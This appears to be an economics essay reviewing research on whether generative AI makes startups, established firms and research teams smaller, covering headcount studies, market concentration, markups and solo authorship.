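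Faster work by employees doesn't seem to explain why AI-native firms are smaller. Their job advertisements mentioned tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as those of other startups, but firms that mentioned the tools were no smaller once Kim and Koning accounted for other differences. The smaller firms were those that built AI into what they sell. Job advertisements are a crude measure, though, since a firm can use a tool without mentioning it.

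AI-native firms had fewer employees than their peers. The gap was largest in service industries such as healthcare and media, where they had only about 30 percent of their peers' headcount. Gamma, which makes presentation software, can serve millions of users with a staff of about 30 because customers describe the slides they want and the software produces them. A design agency, by contrast, needs more designers as it takes on more clients, even if AI makes each designer faster.

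This makes the 25 percent figure harder to interpret. Gamma is a software company, not an agency that shrank, and software companies served millions of customers with small staffs long before generative AI. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between selling software and selling people's time. Founders who prefer small teams may also be more likely to start AI companies. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations and do not claim that AI caused the difference.

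### Startups that were already hiring when ChatGPT arrived

Studying firms that hired their staff before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is one way around the problem that firms choose whether to use AI. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. They used the jobs employees held just before the release to calculate each firm's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect. They then compared changes in headcount at more and less exposed firms, both within industries and within states.

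According to their estimate, a startup's headcount after the release changed by a factor of

e^(−0.078 × exposure)

relative to a startup with no exposure. If AI could affect every task, exposure would be 1 and the firm would lose about 8 percent of its staff. But the average exposure was 0.31, which gives a loss of about 2.4 percent, or a quarter of one job in a firm of 11 people. Gupta and colleagues give 3.1 percent for a typical startup, because they use an exposure of 0.405 in that calculation. Either way, the effect on an ordinary startup was small.

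The reduction in headcount was larger where founders knew how to use the technology. At full exposure, startups led by someone with a computer science degree shrank by about 19 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for those with nontechnical founders. The effect also depended on which tasks AI could do. Headcount fell by roughly 14 percent if AI could do the central tasks of every job, but rose by about 19 percent if it could help only with supplementary tasks, such as documentation for someone who mainly does other work.

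The startups shrank because more people left, while hiring barely changed. Many of those who left went to lower-paid jobs, and more of them than before spent at least six months out of work, so most probably didn't leave by choice. Meanwhile, the exposed startups became more likely to rank among the top sellers. Their code contributions rose by 64 percent at full exposure, though more code does not always lead to more finished software.

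### More firms, with fewer people in each

AI could also affect how many firms start. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked American industries by how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks in each industry's jobs. After 2022, the number of new firms grew by over 20 percent more in the top half of industries than in the bottom half. The extra firms were mostly small, and the growth was strongest outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states where venture capital is concentrated.

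Bena and colleagues measured employment in a narrower group, innovative startups in the Crunchbase database, which averaged 4.6 employees at the end of their first calendar year. In the exposed industries, that average fell by nearly 25 percent relative to the others, or about one person per startup. This matches Kim and Koning's 25 percent only by coincidence, because Bena and colleagues measured a change over time in whole groups of industries, including startups with no AI product.

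Bena and colleagues also classified individual startups by whether they sold AI products and whether they used AI internally. Those selling AI products began with an average of 4.69 employees before the spread of generative AI and 3.87 after it, while the size of other startups hardly changed. However, startups that used AI internally began with 7.56 employees in the early period and 5.35 in the later one, compared with four to five at those with no sign of using it. AI may not be the reason they were larger, because the evidence of AI use came from company blogs, job advertisements and interviews, which larger startups are more likely to have. Still, this is another indication that using AI tools doesn't by itself make a startup small.

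New firms have also become smaller in China. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, examined over 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometers and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with patents gained about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China.

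All of this growth came from firms with registered capital below one million yuan, while the number of larger new firms fell. Founding teams also got smaller, and repeat founders started smaller companies than they had before. But registered capital is a legal figure and a poor measure of how many people a company employs, and some registered companies may never do any business.

*Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) is based on payroll records from Gusto, which runs payroll for small businesses and employs Bowen as an economist. In information and professional services, firms founded in 2024 had 6 percent fewer employees after 12 months than firms founded in 2023. The gap was 16 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10 percent in other technology hubs, but there was no meaningful change elsewhere. Other industries showed no significant difference.

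Higher interest rates could explain some of this. Seldo, in *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?*, asks whether startups are smaller because of AI or because they have generally become more efficient. When borrowing is expensive and investors are cautious, founders have good reason to put off hiring even without AI. Bowen argues that rates can't be the cause because they peaked in August 2023 and began to fall in late 2024, so the later firms had easier financing. But a firm founded in January 2024 spent most of its first year before rates fell, so the difference in financing between the two years is unclear.

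Comparing firms in the same period solves most of this problem, since financing is expensive for all of them. The comparison could still mislead if software startups depend on investors more than restaurants do, so Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis without firms that had raised venture capital before ChatGPT. The result held. A shortage of money also probably doesn't explain the size of the AI startups Kim and Koning studied, which raised about 20 percent more capital per employee than their peers.

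### Do the extra firms make up for the smaller ones?

The table shows how differently the studies measure size, and which of them also measure jobs.

| Study | Comparison | Headcount per firm | Number of new firms | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Koning | AI-native and other startups of the same industry and year | −25% (Y Combinator), −12% (PitchBook) | Not measured | Not measured |
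| Gupta and colleagues | Existing startups with more and less exposure | −8% at full exposure, about −2.4% at average exposure | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gupta and colleagues | Markets with more and less exposure | −7% for new startups | +6% | No clear change in all startups |
| Bena and colleagues | Industries with more and less exposure | −25% for new Crunchbase startups | +20% | +7% in firms aged 0–1 |
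| Bowen | Firms founded in 2024 and in 2023 | −6% after 12 months | Not measured | Not measured |

Bena and colleagues found that employment in firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent in exposed industries, relative to less exposed ones, and that monthly earnings in these firms rose by about 5 percent. Combined with the 20 percent rise in the number of new firms, the employment figure implies that the average new firm became about 10 percent smaller. The 25 percent decline in size they reported applies only to Crunchbase startups, while the figures for employment and the number of firms cover businesses of every kind.

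Gupta and colleagues grouped startups into markets, each consisting of one industry in one state, and compared markets above and below the median exposure. Total startup employment fell by 0.5 percent in the more exposed markets, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Employment in newly founded startups rose by about 5 percent, close to the figure from Bena and colleagues, but existing startups were shrinking. The two studies' totals differ mainly because Gupta and colleagues also count the losses at these slightly older startups.

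Neither result is strong evidence about employment in the whole economy. Suppose that firms less than two years old employ 3 of every 100 workers in an industry. A 7.4 percent rise at those firms adds about 0.2 jobs, and a decline of less than 0.25 percent among the other 97 workers would cancel it. Bena and colleagues found no significant change in older firms, but a decline this small would be very hard to detect. New firms may also have hired people who would otherwise have started companies or found work in less exposed industries.

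### An experiment with 515 startups

Kim and Koning also worked with Dahyeon Kim on a randomized experiment, which avoids the problem that founders choose for themselves whether to build around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 startups in a program run by the business school INSEAD. All received about $25,000 in AI tools and credits, plus technical training. A randomly chosen 255 also attended workshops on how AI-native firms such as Gamma had reorganized their work, while the other 260 attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

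*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that startups that studied AI-native firms found 44 percent more uses for AI and completed 12 percent more tasks than the other startups. They were also 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. One startup went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff after building a system that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids.

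The startups' demand for labor did not change. If a firm's revenue almost doubles and its staffing stays the same, it needs about half as much labor per dollar of revenue, but it doesn't get smaller. The animation studio that kept its staff and made more films is a similar case. But the startups hoped to raise 39.5 percent less from investors than the other group did, a difference of about $220,000, as Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

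The program lasted ten weeks, which is hardly enough time to hire anyone, and the researchers measured demand for labor by the roles founders listed, not by headcount. The revenue gains were concentrated among the most successful startups, so the typical startup gained much less than the overall figure. Because both groups had the same AI tools, the experiment tested the value of knowing where to use AI, not whether startups with AI are smaller than startups without it.

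The lower demand for capital fits what investors did in the wider market. Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms with many investments in exposed industries made about 8 percent more first investments, and that these were about 12 percent smaller. If each startup needs less money, the same fund can back more startups, which is one way smaller firms can lead to more firms.

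### Companies with one employee

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he and other technology executives have a betting pool on the year of the first one-person company worth a billion dollars. Gupta and colleagues quote this as an example of what people in Silicon Valley expect, but none of these studies identifies such a company.

There is better evidence that more founders begin alone. Bena and colleagues found that the number of startups with a single employee rose markedly in exposed industries after 2022. In less exposed industries, the number with more than ten people rose instead. But they counted employees at the end of the founding year, when many companies that later grow large still have only one or two people.

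Evidence of large revenues is mostly anecdotal. Microsoft's *What can AI native startups teach the rest of us* describes an AI staffing firm with one employee that was on track to make $2 million in its first year. Microsoft sells AI tools, and the figure is a projection. Revenue can also be misleading for staffing firms. Suppose clients pay a firm $2 million and it passes $1.7 million on to the workers it places. The owner is left with $300,000, and dozens of people may be doing the work, although the firm has one employee.

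Freelancers create a similar problem for every headcount in this area. A startup that replaces two employees with two freelancers looks smaller, though just as many people work for it. If a startup replaces freelance designers with AI, fewer people work for it, but its official headcount stays the same. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that businesses that had spent the largest share of their budgets on online labor marketplaces were more likely to replace that spending with AI. The most exposed businesses spent about three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from this labor.

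LinkedIn profiles do not solve this, because some freelancers list their clients as employers and some employees have no profile. Kim and Koning, Gupta and colleagues, and Bena and colleagues all take their startup headcounts from the same collection of profiles, so an error in it could affect all three studies. Gusto's payroll records and the government data behind the 7.4 percent rise in employment are a useful check, but they generally omit freelancers too.

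### Do lean firms stay lean?

Firms founded since ChatGPT are at most four years old, so nobody knows how large they will be at ten. In the Y Combinator sample, which provides the longest comparison, AI startups remained smaller than their peers for at least three years after the program. But a firm can hire quickly and still be smaller than its peers.

*The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Lovable, whose AI tool lets people build software by describing what they want, grew from 45 employees in July 2025 to 146 in March 2026. Over those eight months, its annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) rose from $100 million to more than $400 million. At its July 2025 revenue per employee, Lovable would have needed about 180 people to earn $400 million, so it became more productive. Most of its growth still came with more staff.

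The company's revenue has continued to rise, reaching $500 million in June 2026 by the company's own report (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*) and $600 million in September (Constantin, 2026, *Now you can have an agent navigate it*). Some of the new employees are probably in sales. Lovable first spread without a large sales team, but it hired an executive to run sales when its revenue was about $200 million, and it sells its version for large companies only through salespeople. Winning these customers takes work that AI has not fully replaced, so hiring can start again after the product has become cheap to build.

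Other founders want their companies to stay small. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) describes several, including the founders of the email company Shortwave, which went from 15 employees to six. Such companies may stay small for longer, but turning down growth to keep a team small is different from being able to grow without hiring.

High revenue per employee doesn't necessarily mean that a few people now create as much value as a large staff once did, because companies that build on AI models pay large sums to their model and computing suppliers. The coding company Cursor had revenue of $3.1 million for each of its 60 employees, according to Sifted's *Tiny teams big revenue*. Rike and Buchanan put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 23 percent in April 2026. At that margin, $3.1 million in revenue would leave about $710,000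 per employee, before salaries and other expenses.

For less exceptional companies, this can remove most of the advantage. Rike and Buchanan cite an average of $1.13 million in first-year revenue per employee at the fastest-growing AI companies tracked by the investment firm Bessemer, with a gross margin of about 25 percent, which leaves roughly $280,000 per employee. The median listed company that sells software to businesses has revenue of about $400,000 per employee, of which it would keep $300,000 at a gross margin of 75 percent.

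## Do large firms gain more from AI than small ones?

Startups employ only a small part of the workforce, so AI's effect on firm size depends mostly on established companies. In the United States, jobs had been shifting to the largest companies long before generative AI. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) reports that firms with more than 5,000 employees had 28 percent of American jobs in 1987 and 34 percent in 2016. AI could strengthen this trend if large firms gain more from it than small ones.

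### Superstar firms

Autor and colleagues try to explain why wages have become a smaller share of national income in most rich countries, starting from differences between firms in the same industry. The most productive firms can charge less than their rivals and still earn more on each sale, so they spend less on wages per dollar of sales. If customers become more sensitive to price, perhaps because they can compare offers online, these firms take sales from the rest. A small advantage can then bring a very large market share, as it does for Rosen's star performers.

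Suppose the leading firm in an industry spends 20 percent of its revenue on wages, and its rivals spend 40 percent. If the leader has a fifth of all sales, wages take up 36 percent of the industry's revenue. If its share grows to half, wages fall to 30 percent of the industry's revenue, although no firm has changed how it works. If everyone earns the same and total sales stay constant, the industry loses a sixth of its jobs. The leader's share of sales rises by 30 percentage points, but its share of jobs rises by only 22, from 11 to 33 percent.

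American data from 1982 to 2012 show this pattern. In manufacturing, wages fell by 16 percentage points as a share of value added, which is revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchases. The average surviving firm's wage share fell by only 3 points. The other 13 came from the growth of firms that already spent relatively little on wages. Across the economy, Autor and colleagues found that concentration rose faster in sales than in employment. By one estimate, which they call highly speculative, rising concentration explains about half of the fall in wages as a share of sales in the economy outside finance, but only a tenth of the fall in manufacturing.

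Other economists think large firms grow because weaker enforcement of American competition law leaves them with less competition, not because they are better. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration also rose in Europe, where the authorities have been stricter. They add that the industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in productivity and patents, with little sign of higher prices. Weak competition may still explain concentration in some industries, and they mention healthcare as a possible case.

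Mergers can also raise concentration without making anyone more productive. If two firms that each have 10 percent of a market merge, the new firm has 20 percent. But mergers are a poor explanation for the faster productivity growth unless the merged firms also cut their costs.

Leading firms may also have become harder to copy. Autor and colleagues gauged how fast ideas spread by measuring how quickly new patents collect citations. Where the share of citations that arrived within five years fell by 10 percentage points, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. If this explanation is right, AI's effect depends on whether firms rent the same tools or build their own, which rivals can't easily imitate.

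### Did computers make firms smaller or larger?

Research on whether earlier information technology favored large firms is mixed. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1994) compared American industries and found that average firm size fell after investment in computers. Computers and networks made it cheaper to find suppliers and deal with them, so companies could buy things they used to make themselves.

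Using Census data on individual firms from 2004 to 2013, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found that an extra $60 of technology spending per worker went with two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. The link with revenue was significant only for larger firms, which gained much more in sales than in staff. The researchers call this "scale without mass". They believe the spending caused these gains, partly because the results held when they used the share of desk workers in each industry to predict technology spending. But that test would mislead if industries with many desk workers grew for other reasons.

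Erik Brynjolfsson worked on both studies, so the contrast is not a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. It may reflect a change in how companies used computers. By the 2000s, a chain could write a procedure into software once and copy it to every branch, as CVS did in 4,000 pharmacies. The software cost about the same to develop for 40 pharmacies as for 4,000, so the largest chains paid the least per branch.

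The two studies also measured different things, and both could be right about the same industry. Suppose an industry has one firm with 1,000 employees and nine with 100 each. The large firm grows to 1,500, and ten new firms enter with 20 employees each. Average firm size falls from 190 employees to 130, while the largest firm's share of jobs rises from 53 to 58 percent.

### Which firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent said yes between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms had 32 percent of all employees, so the average user was about twice as large as the average non-user. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

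Large firms also led in adopting AI before generative AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues) reports that fewer than 6 percent of American firms used any of five AI technologies, such as machine vision, in 2018, but these firms employed just over 18 percent of workers.

The table gives more recent Census figures from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). They are averages of six surveys up to early October 2026.

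| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

From December 2025 to May 2026, AI use grew only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, 37 percent of the largest firms used AI, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the smallest. AI use has since risen by more than 3 percentage points in both groups. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more often than those with five to 19.

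The survey exaggerates the lead of large firms because it counts a company as a user if any part of it uses AI, and large companies have more parts. If each department had a 10 percent chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with one department would have a 10 percent chance of counting as a user, and a firm with ten a 65 percent chance. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer functions. Only about 10 percent of businesses responded to the survey, as Bonney and colleagues note, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

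Spending records show higher AI use but a similar ranking by firm size. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes data from the company Ramp in which more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Small businesses were less likely to pay for it than medium-sized and large ones, but industry mattered much more than size.

### Using AI and gaining from it

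Firms that use AI don't necessarily benefit much. The Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the past six months. In the winter of 2025–2026, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change, with similar answers from small and large firms, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). If all the firms that reported a change use AI, they make up about a quarter of AI users. But the survey counts firms, so a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs has the same weight as a shop that hires one assistant.

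*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of manufacturers using data from 2017 and 2021, found that AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run before performance improved. A large company can usually survive such a period more easily than a small one. Small firms may avoid much of this initial loss with generative AI, though, because a chatbot subscription should be less disruptive than rebuilding a production line.

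Large and small firms have different plans for their staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025. The table shows the changes the executives expected from AI in 2026 and their planned spending.

| | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of employees | +0.08% | −0.7% |
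| Change in revenue per employee | +1.62% | +2.41% |
| Median AI spending | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median AI spending per employee | $357 | $258 |

Executives at large firms expected a greater gain in revenue per employee than those at small firms. But adding the expected change in staff to the expected change in revenue per employee gives total revenue growth of about 1.7 percent for both groups. The executives therefore expected large firms to achieve the same growth with fewer people, but did not expect AI to move sales from small firms to large ones.

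Small firms would not create enough jobs to replace those lost at large firms. A company with 10,000 employees that cuts jobs at the average rate for large firms would lose 70, and it would take 1,750 firms with 50 employees each, adding jobs at the average rate for small firms, to replace them. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that the whole economy will lose about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent of the workforce, with a margin of error of about 240,000 jobs.

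The new jobs would also differ from the ones lost. Executives expected routine office work to shrink mostly at large firms and technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to grow mostly at small ones. A clerk who loses a job at a large insurance company may not qualify for one that opens at a small software firm.

These are forecasts, and companies may hire more or less than their executives planned. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

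### Has AI made industries more concentrated?

Before generative AI, large firms seem to have gained more. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2010 and 2018, large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more when they did. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

This link has since weakened. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) used job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of investment in AI, and compared industries with at least five publicly listed companies. The table shows what happened in industries whose AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more, which is a fairly large difference between industries. The markup is a product's price relative to the cost of making it.

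| Period | Change in the largest firm's share of sales | Change in the average markup |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | +8.1 percentage points | about +5% |
| 2019–2025 | +0.1 percentage points | about +4% |

The later figure for the largest firm's share has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so an effect as large as the earlier one is very unlikely.

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a firm must pay a fixed cost to use AI. As a simpler example, suppose an industry has three firms, with sales of €100 million, €30 million and €10 million. A firm that uses AI sells 20 percent more and earns extra yearly profit equal to 5 percent of its original sales, before paying for the AI system. The system's yearly cost is the same for every firm.

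| Yearly cost of the system | Firms that use AI | Largest firm's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| €6m | None | 71.4% |
| €2m | The largest | 75.0% |
| €1m | The two largest | 72.3% |
| €0.4m | All three | 71.4% |

Concentration rises while only the largest firm can justify the cost of adopting AI, then falls as the others adopt it too. In this example, it only returns to its original level. For concentration to fall below that level, AI would have to help small firms proportionally more than large ones.

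In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI. The Census Bureau's figure is already 18 percent, so they expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further. But the Census figure depends heavily on how the Bureau words its question. It was about 10 percent until November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of firms use AI. A model fitted to one of these other rates could have a different turning point, so the 15 percent threshold is a weak basis for a forecast.

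The weaker link with concentration could also result from limits in the data. In 2012, a company that wanted AI usually needed specialists to build it, so job advertisements were a reasonable sign of who was investing. They are less reliable now that a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without advertising any AI jobs. The data also cover only listed companies, so they leave out most of the small firms whose adoption is supposed to reduce concentration. The evidence shows that the pattern of the 2010s has not simply continued, but it can't confirm that small firms are the reason.

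### What favors each side

Large firms can spread the cost of setting up AI over more customers. Suppose a new feature costs €500,000 to build and earns €1 a month per customer. A company with 10 million customers recovers the cost in a day and a half, while one with 10,000 customers needs more than four years. If AI reduces the cost of building the feature to €5,000, the small company recovers it in two weeks, so the project becomes worthwhile for it too. The large company still earns a thousand times as much from the feature because it still has a thousand times as many customers.

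Data can help large firms too. An insurer with millions of past claims can train an AI system to recognize fraud, but a new insurer has no such records. General-purpose language models weaken this advantage because they come already trained on large amounts of other data. Firooz and colleagues cite research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes on two earlier changes in technology. Cheaper computing, after the launch of Amazon's cloud service, favored large companies with a lot of data. Better processing of raw data, including by language models, helped smaller firms that had used little AI, and concentration fell. Firooz and colleagues let firms in their model improve AI with their own data, and concentration still rose at first and then fell.

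Small firms benefit most from being able to pay for AI as they use it, because they don't have to guess how much they will need or hire a team to run it. Executives at small firms said subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of their AI spending, compared with 54 percent at large firms, which do more of their own development and buy more hardware. However, a small firm's rivals can rent the same tools, so it may have to pass much of the gain on to customers. If the few companies that develop the leading models raise their prices, they will take part of the gain too.

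New firms also have no old systems to replace. A company with ten employees can change how it handles contracts in a week, while a bank may have to connect AI to several generations of software and retrain thousands of people. Such changes can matter more than the tools themselves, as they did in the INSEAD experiment with startups. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, but so do more productive firms, which are often large. Age may therefore be a greater obstacle than size, and a large, young company could have the advantages of both size and youth.

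The outcome will probably differ between industries. Large firms should gain more where AI needs a company's own records, has to fit into complicated systems, or improves a product that already has millions of users. Small firms have a better chance where an ordinary AI subscription is enough for most of the work and customers are willing to switch.

### Market share and market power

A large market share doesn't always give a firm power over its customers. If customers can easily switch to another supplier, even a firm with half of all sales has to keep its prices low. Economists therefore also look at markups, since a firm with little competition can charge much more than its costs.

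Markups can rise without a change in market concentration. Suppose every firm in an industry sells a product for €100 that costs €80 to make. AI reduces the cost to €60, and all the firms lower their price to €90. Their market shares stay the same, but the markup rises from 25 to 50 percent because the firms keep half of the saving.

In the study by Firooz and colleagues, markups kept rising with AI investment after 2019, although the link between AI investment and concentration had disappeared. This could mean that firms with AI face less pressure to pass on their savings. Accounting could also explain part of the rise, because the study calculates markups from sales and the direct cost of the goods sold. If a company replaces production staff with AI and records the subscription as a general expense, its direct costs fall and its measured markup rises, even if its total costs and prices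 stay the same.

AI can affect prices more directly when companies use it to set them. According to research by Adams and colleagues, which the San Francisco Fed economists cite, large firms are more likely to use AI this way, and those that do have grown faster and raised their markups.

A policy that reduces concentration may therefore do little about markups. Firooz and colleagues modeled a subsidy for firms that use AI, set at about 3 percent of revenue. It led smaller firms to adopt AI and reduced the largest firms' share of sales, but the average markup rose. The economy in the model was still better off overall, because the productivity gain outweighed the harm from higher markups.

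## Can one person with AI do the work of a team?

A firm's headcount depends partly on how many people it puts on each project. A team gives a project more working hours and knowledge that one person doesn't have. If AI can supply enough of both, a firm can hand the project to one employee.

### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The published version covers 791 professionals who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024 and worked on real problems from their own business units, such as the need for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development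 with someone from the commercial side, as the company's early product teams usually do.

Participants came up with five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped. The table gives average scores relative to those of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

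| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average score | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When people had AI, adding a second person barely raised the average score, so a company could have two people work separately and get two proposals of about the same quality instead of one.

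Pairs with AI were the most likely to write a top proposal, although their lead over individuals with AI falls just short of statistical significance. The lead also disappears when measured per person. A hundred people working alone with AI would write about 7.7 top proposals, and the same hundred in 50 pairs would write 7.5. But the company would have to read 100 proposals from the individuals and only 50 from the pairs.

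Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for those with AI. The AI users still had better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

AI also supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague would have brought. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate very roughly that 60 percent of the gain for individuals came from AI replacing a colleague, and the rest from help that pairs could also use.

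The experiment is good evidence about early ideas, but nobody had to turn a proposal into a product. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, and the study didn't include larger teams. It also used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, so the measured gain is out of date. In the longer INSEAD experiment, startups that learned where to use AI earned more but did not want fewer staff.

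### Why research teams grew

Research provides a much longer record of team size because papers list their authors. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi documented a worldwide shift toward teams across research fields. Jones later attributed it to a "burden of knowledge," in which each person can master a smaller part of a field as it grows, so researchers specialize and have to work together. The shift continued on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, where the share of single-author papers fell from 20.6 percent in 2015 to 10.9 percent in 2024, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026).

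AI could ease this burden, but it won't necessarily make teams smaller. Suppose a study draws on six specialties and each researcher has mastered two, so it takes three people. If AI can cover four specialties, one person is enough. But that person may then attempt a study that draws on 12 specialties. If AI covers eight of them, the study needs two people.

### Larger projects with shorter author lists

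Grant applications suggest that researchers use AI to attempt more. In *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026) studied funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI had larger teams, took on a broader set of tasks and spent more of their budgets on people. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the gains were mostly among the most successful projects.

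The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, also gives AI projects more money. These projects received an average of $675,129 in fiscal year 2025, 13.4 percent more than other projects, according to *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026). Neither comparison shows that AI made the projects bigger, since large laboratories may be more likely to use it.

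*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for the others. They had 31 percent fewer junior scientists, defined as those who had not yet led a project, but only 11 percent fewer established scientists.

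Both results can be right because a project can produce several papers. Suppose a project without AI has eight members and produces two papers, each signed by all eight. A project with AI has ten members and produces five papers, each with four authors. The second project is larger, but its papers have half as many authors. Neither study tests this explanation.

Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. They still published more when compared with scientists who had similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI just attracted the most productive people. But together, the papers that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics, because they clustered in areas with a lot of data. Most of these papers used older methods, such as neural networks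 trained on scientific data, so they are weak evidence about chatbots and coding agents.

### More papers with one author

In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) analyzed over 300 million works in 26 fields and found that the long decline in solo authorship leveled off or reversed around ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The change was strong in computer science, mathematics and psychology, where coauthors often write, code or run statistics. It was almost absent in chemistry and physics, which depend more on laboratories and instruments.

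Alsudais found a faster change in newer data. The share of arXiv papers with one author rose from 11.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 17.0 percent a year later. By early 2026, the share had risen in all eight of the site's subject areas, including physics.

Papers by teams also kept increasing, so single-author papers added to teams' output rather than replacing it. In the first quarter of 2026, researchers posted about 3,100 more single-author papers than a year earlier, and about 9,600 more papers with several authors.

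The new single-author papers also seem to be smaller in scope. Matsui found that researchers who wrote alone after 2022 stayed close to the topics of their earlier joint work, but their papers covered a 23 percent narrower range of topics than papers by researchers who wrote with others. One person with AI may be able to finish a paper without a team, but not necessarily do everything the team did.

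Neither Matsui nor Alsudais claims to show that AI caused the change. Some of the growth may come from people who post many low-quality papers written largely by AI. Matsui found the largest rebound among preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, but also found one in journals. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, which will make later figures harder to compare.

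Among papers with several authors, those with strong signs of AI-written text have only slightly fewer authors. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared articles with strong and weak signs of such text, matching them by journal, field and the authors' earlier careers. Articles with strong signs had 6.13 authors on average, and those with weak signs had 6.39.

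### Fourie's tests

The research-team model described earlier, in which headcount rises and then falls as AI takes over more tasks, predicts that teams will at first grow faster in fields with less physical work. In the first of two tests of this prediction, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields by how much they depended on physical work, such as experiments or fieldwork. The scores ranged from zero in algebra to above 0.9 in organic chemistry. After he adjusted for the two decades of growth in team size in physical fields, teams in the other fields grew slightly faster after 2022, but the difference was not statistically significant.

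He then followed 2,279 research leaders and their 36,186 preprints through December 2025. He compared leaders who did more physical work with those who did less, and found no detectable difference in how the number of authors per paper or the number of papers per leader changed as AI became more capable.

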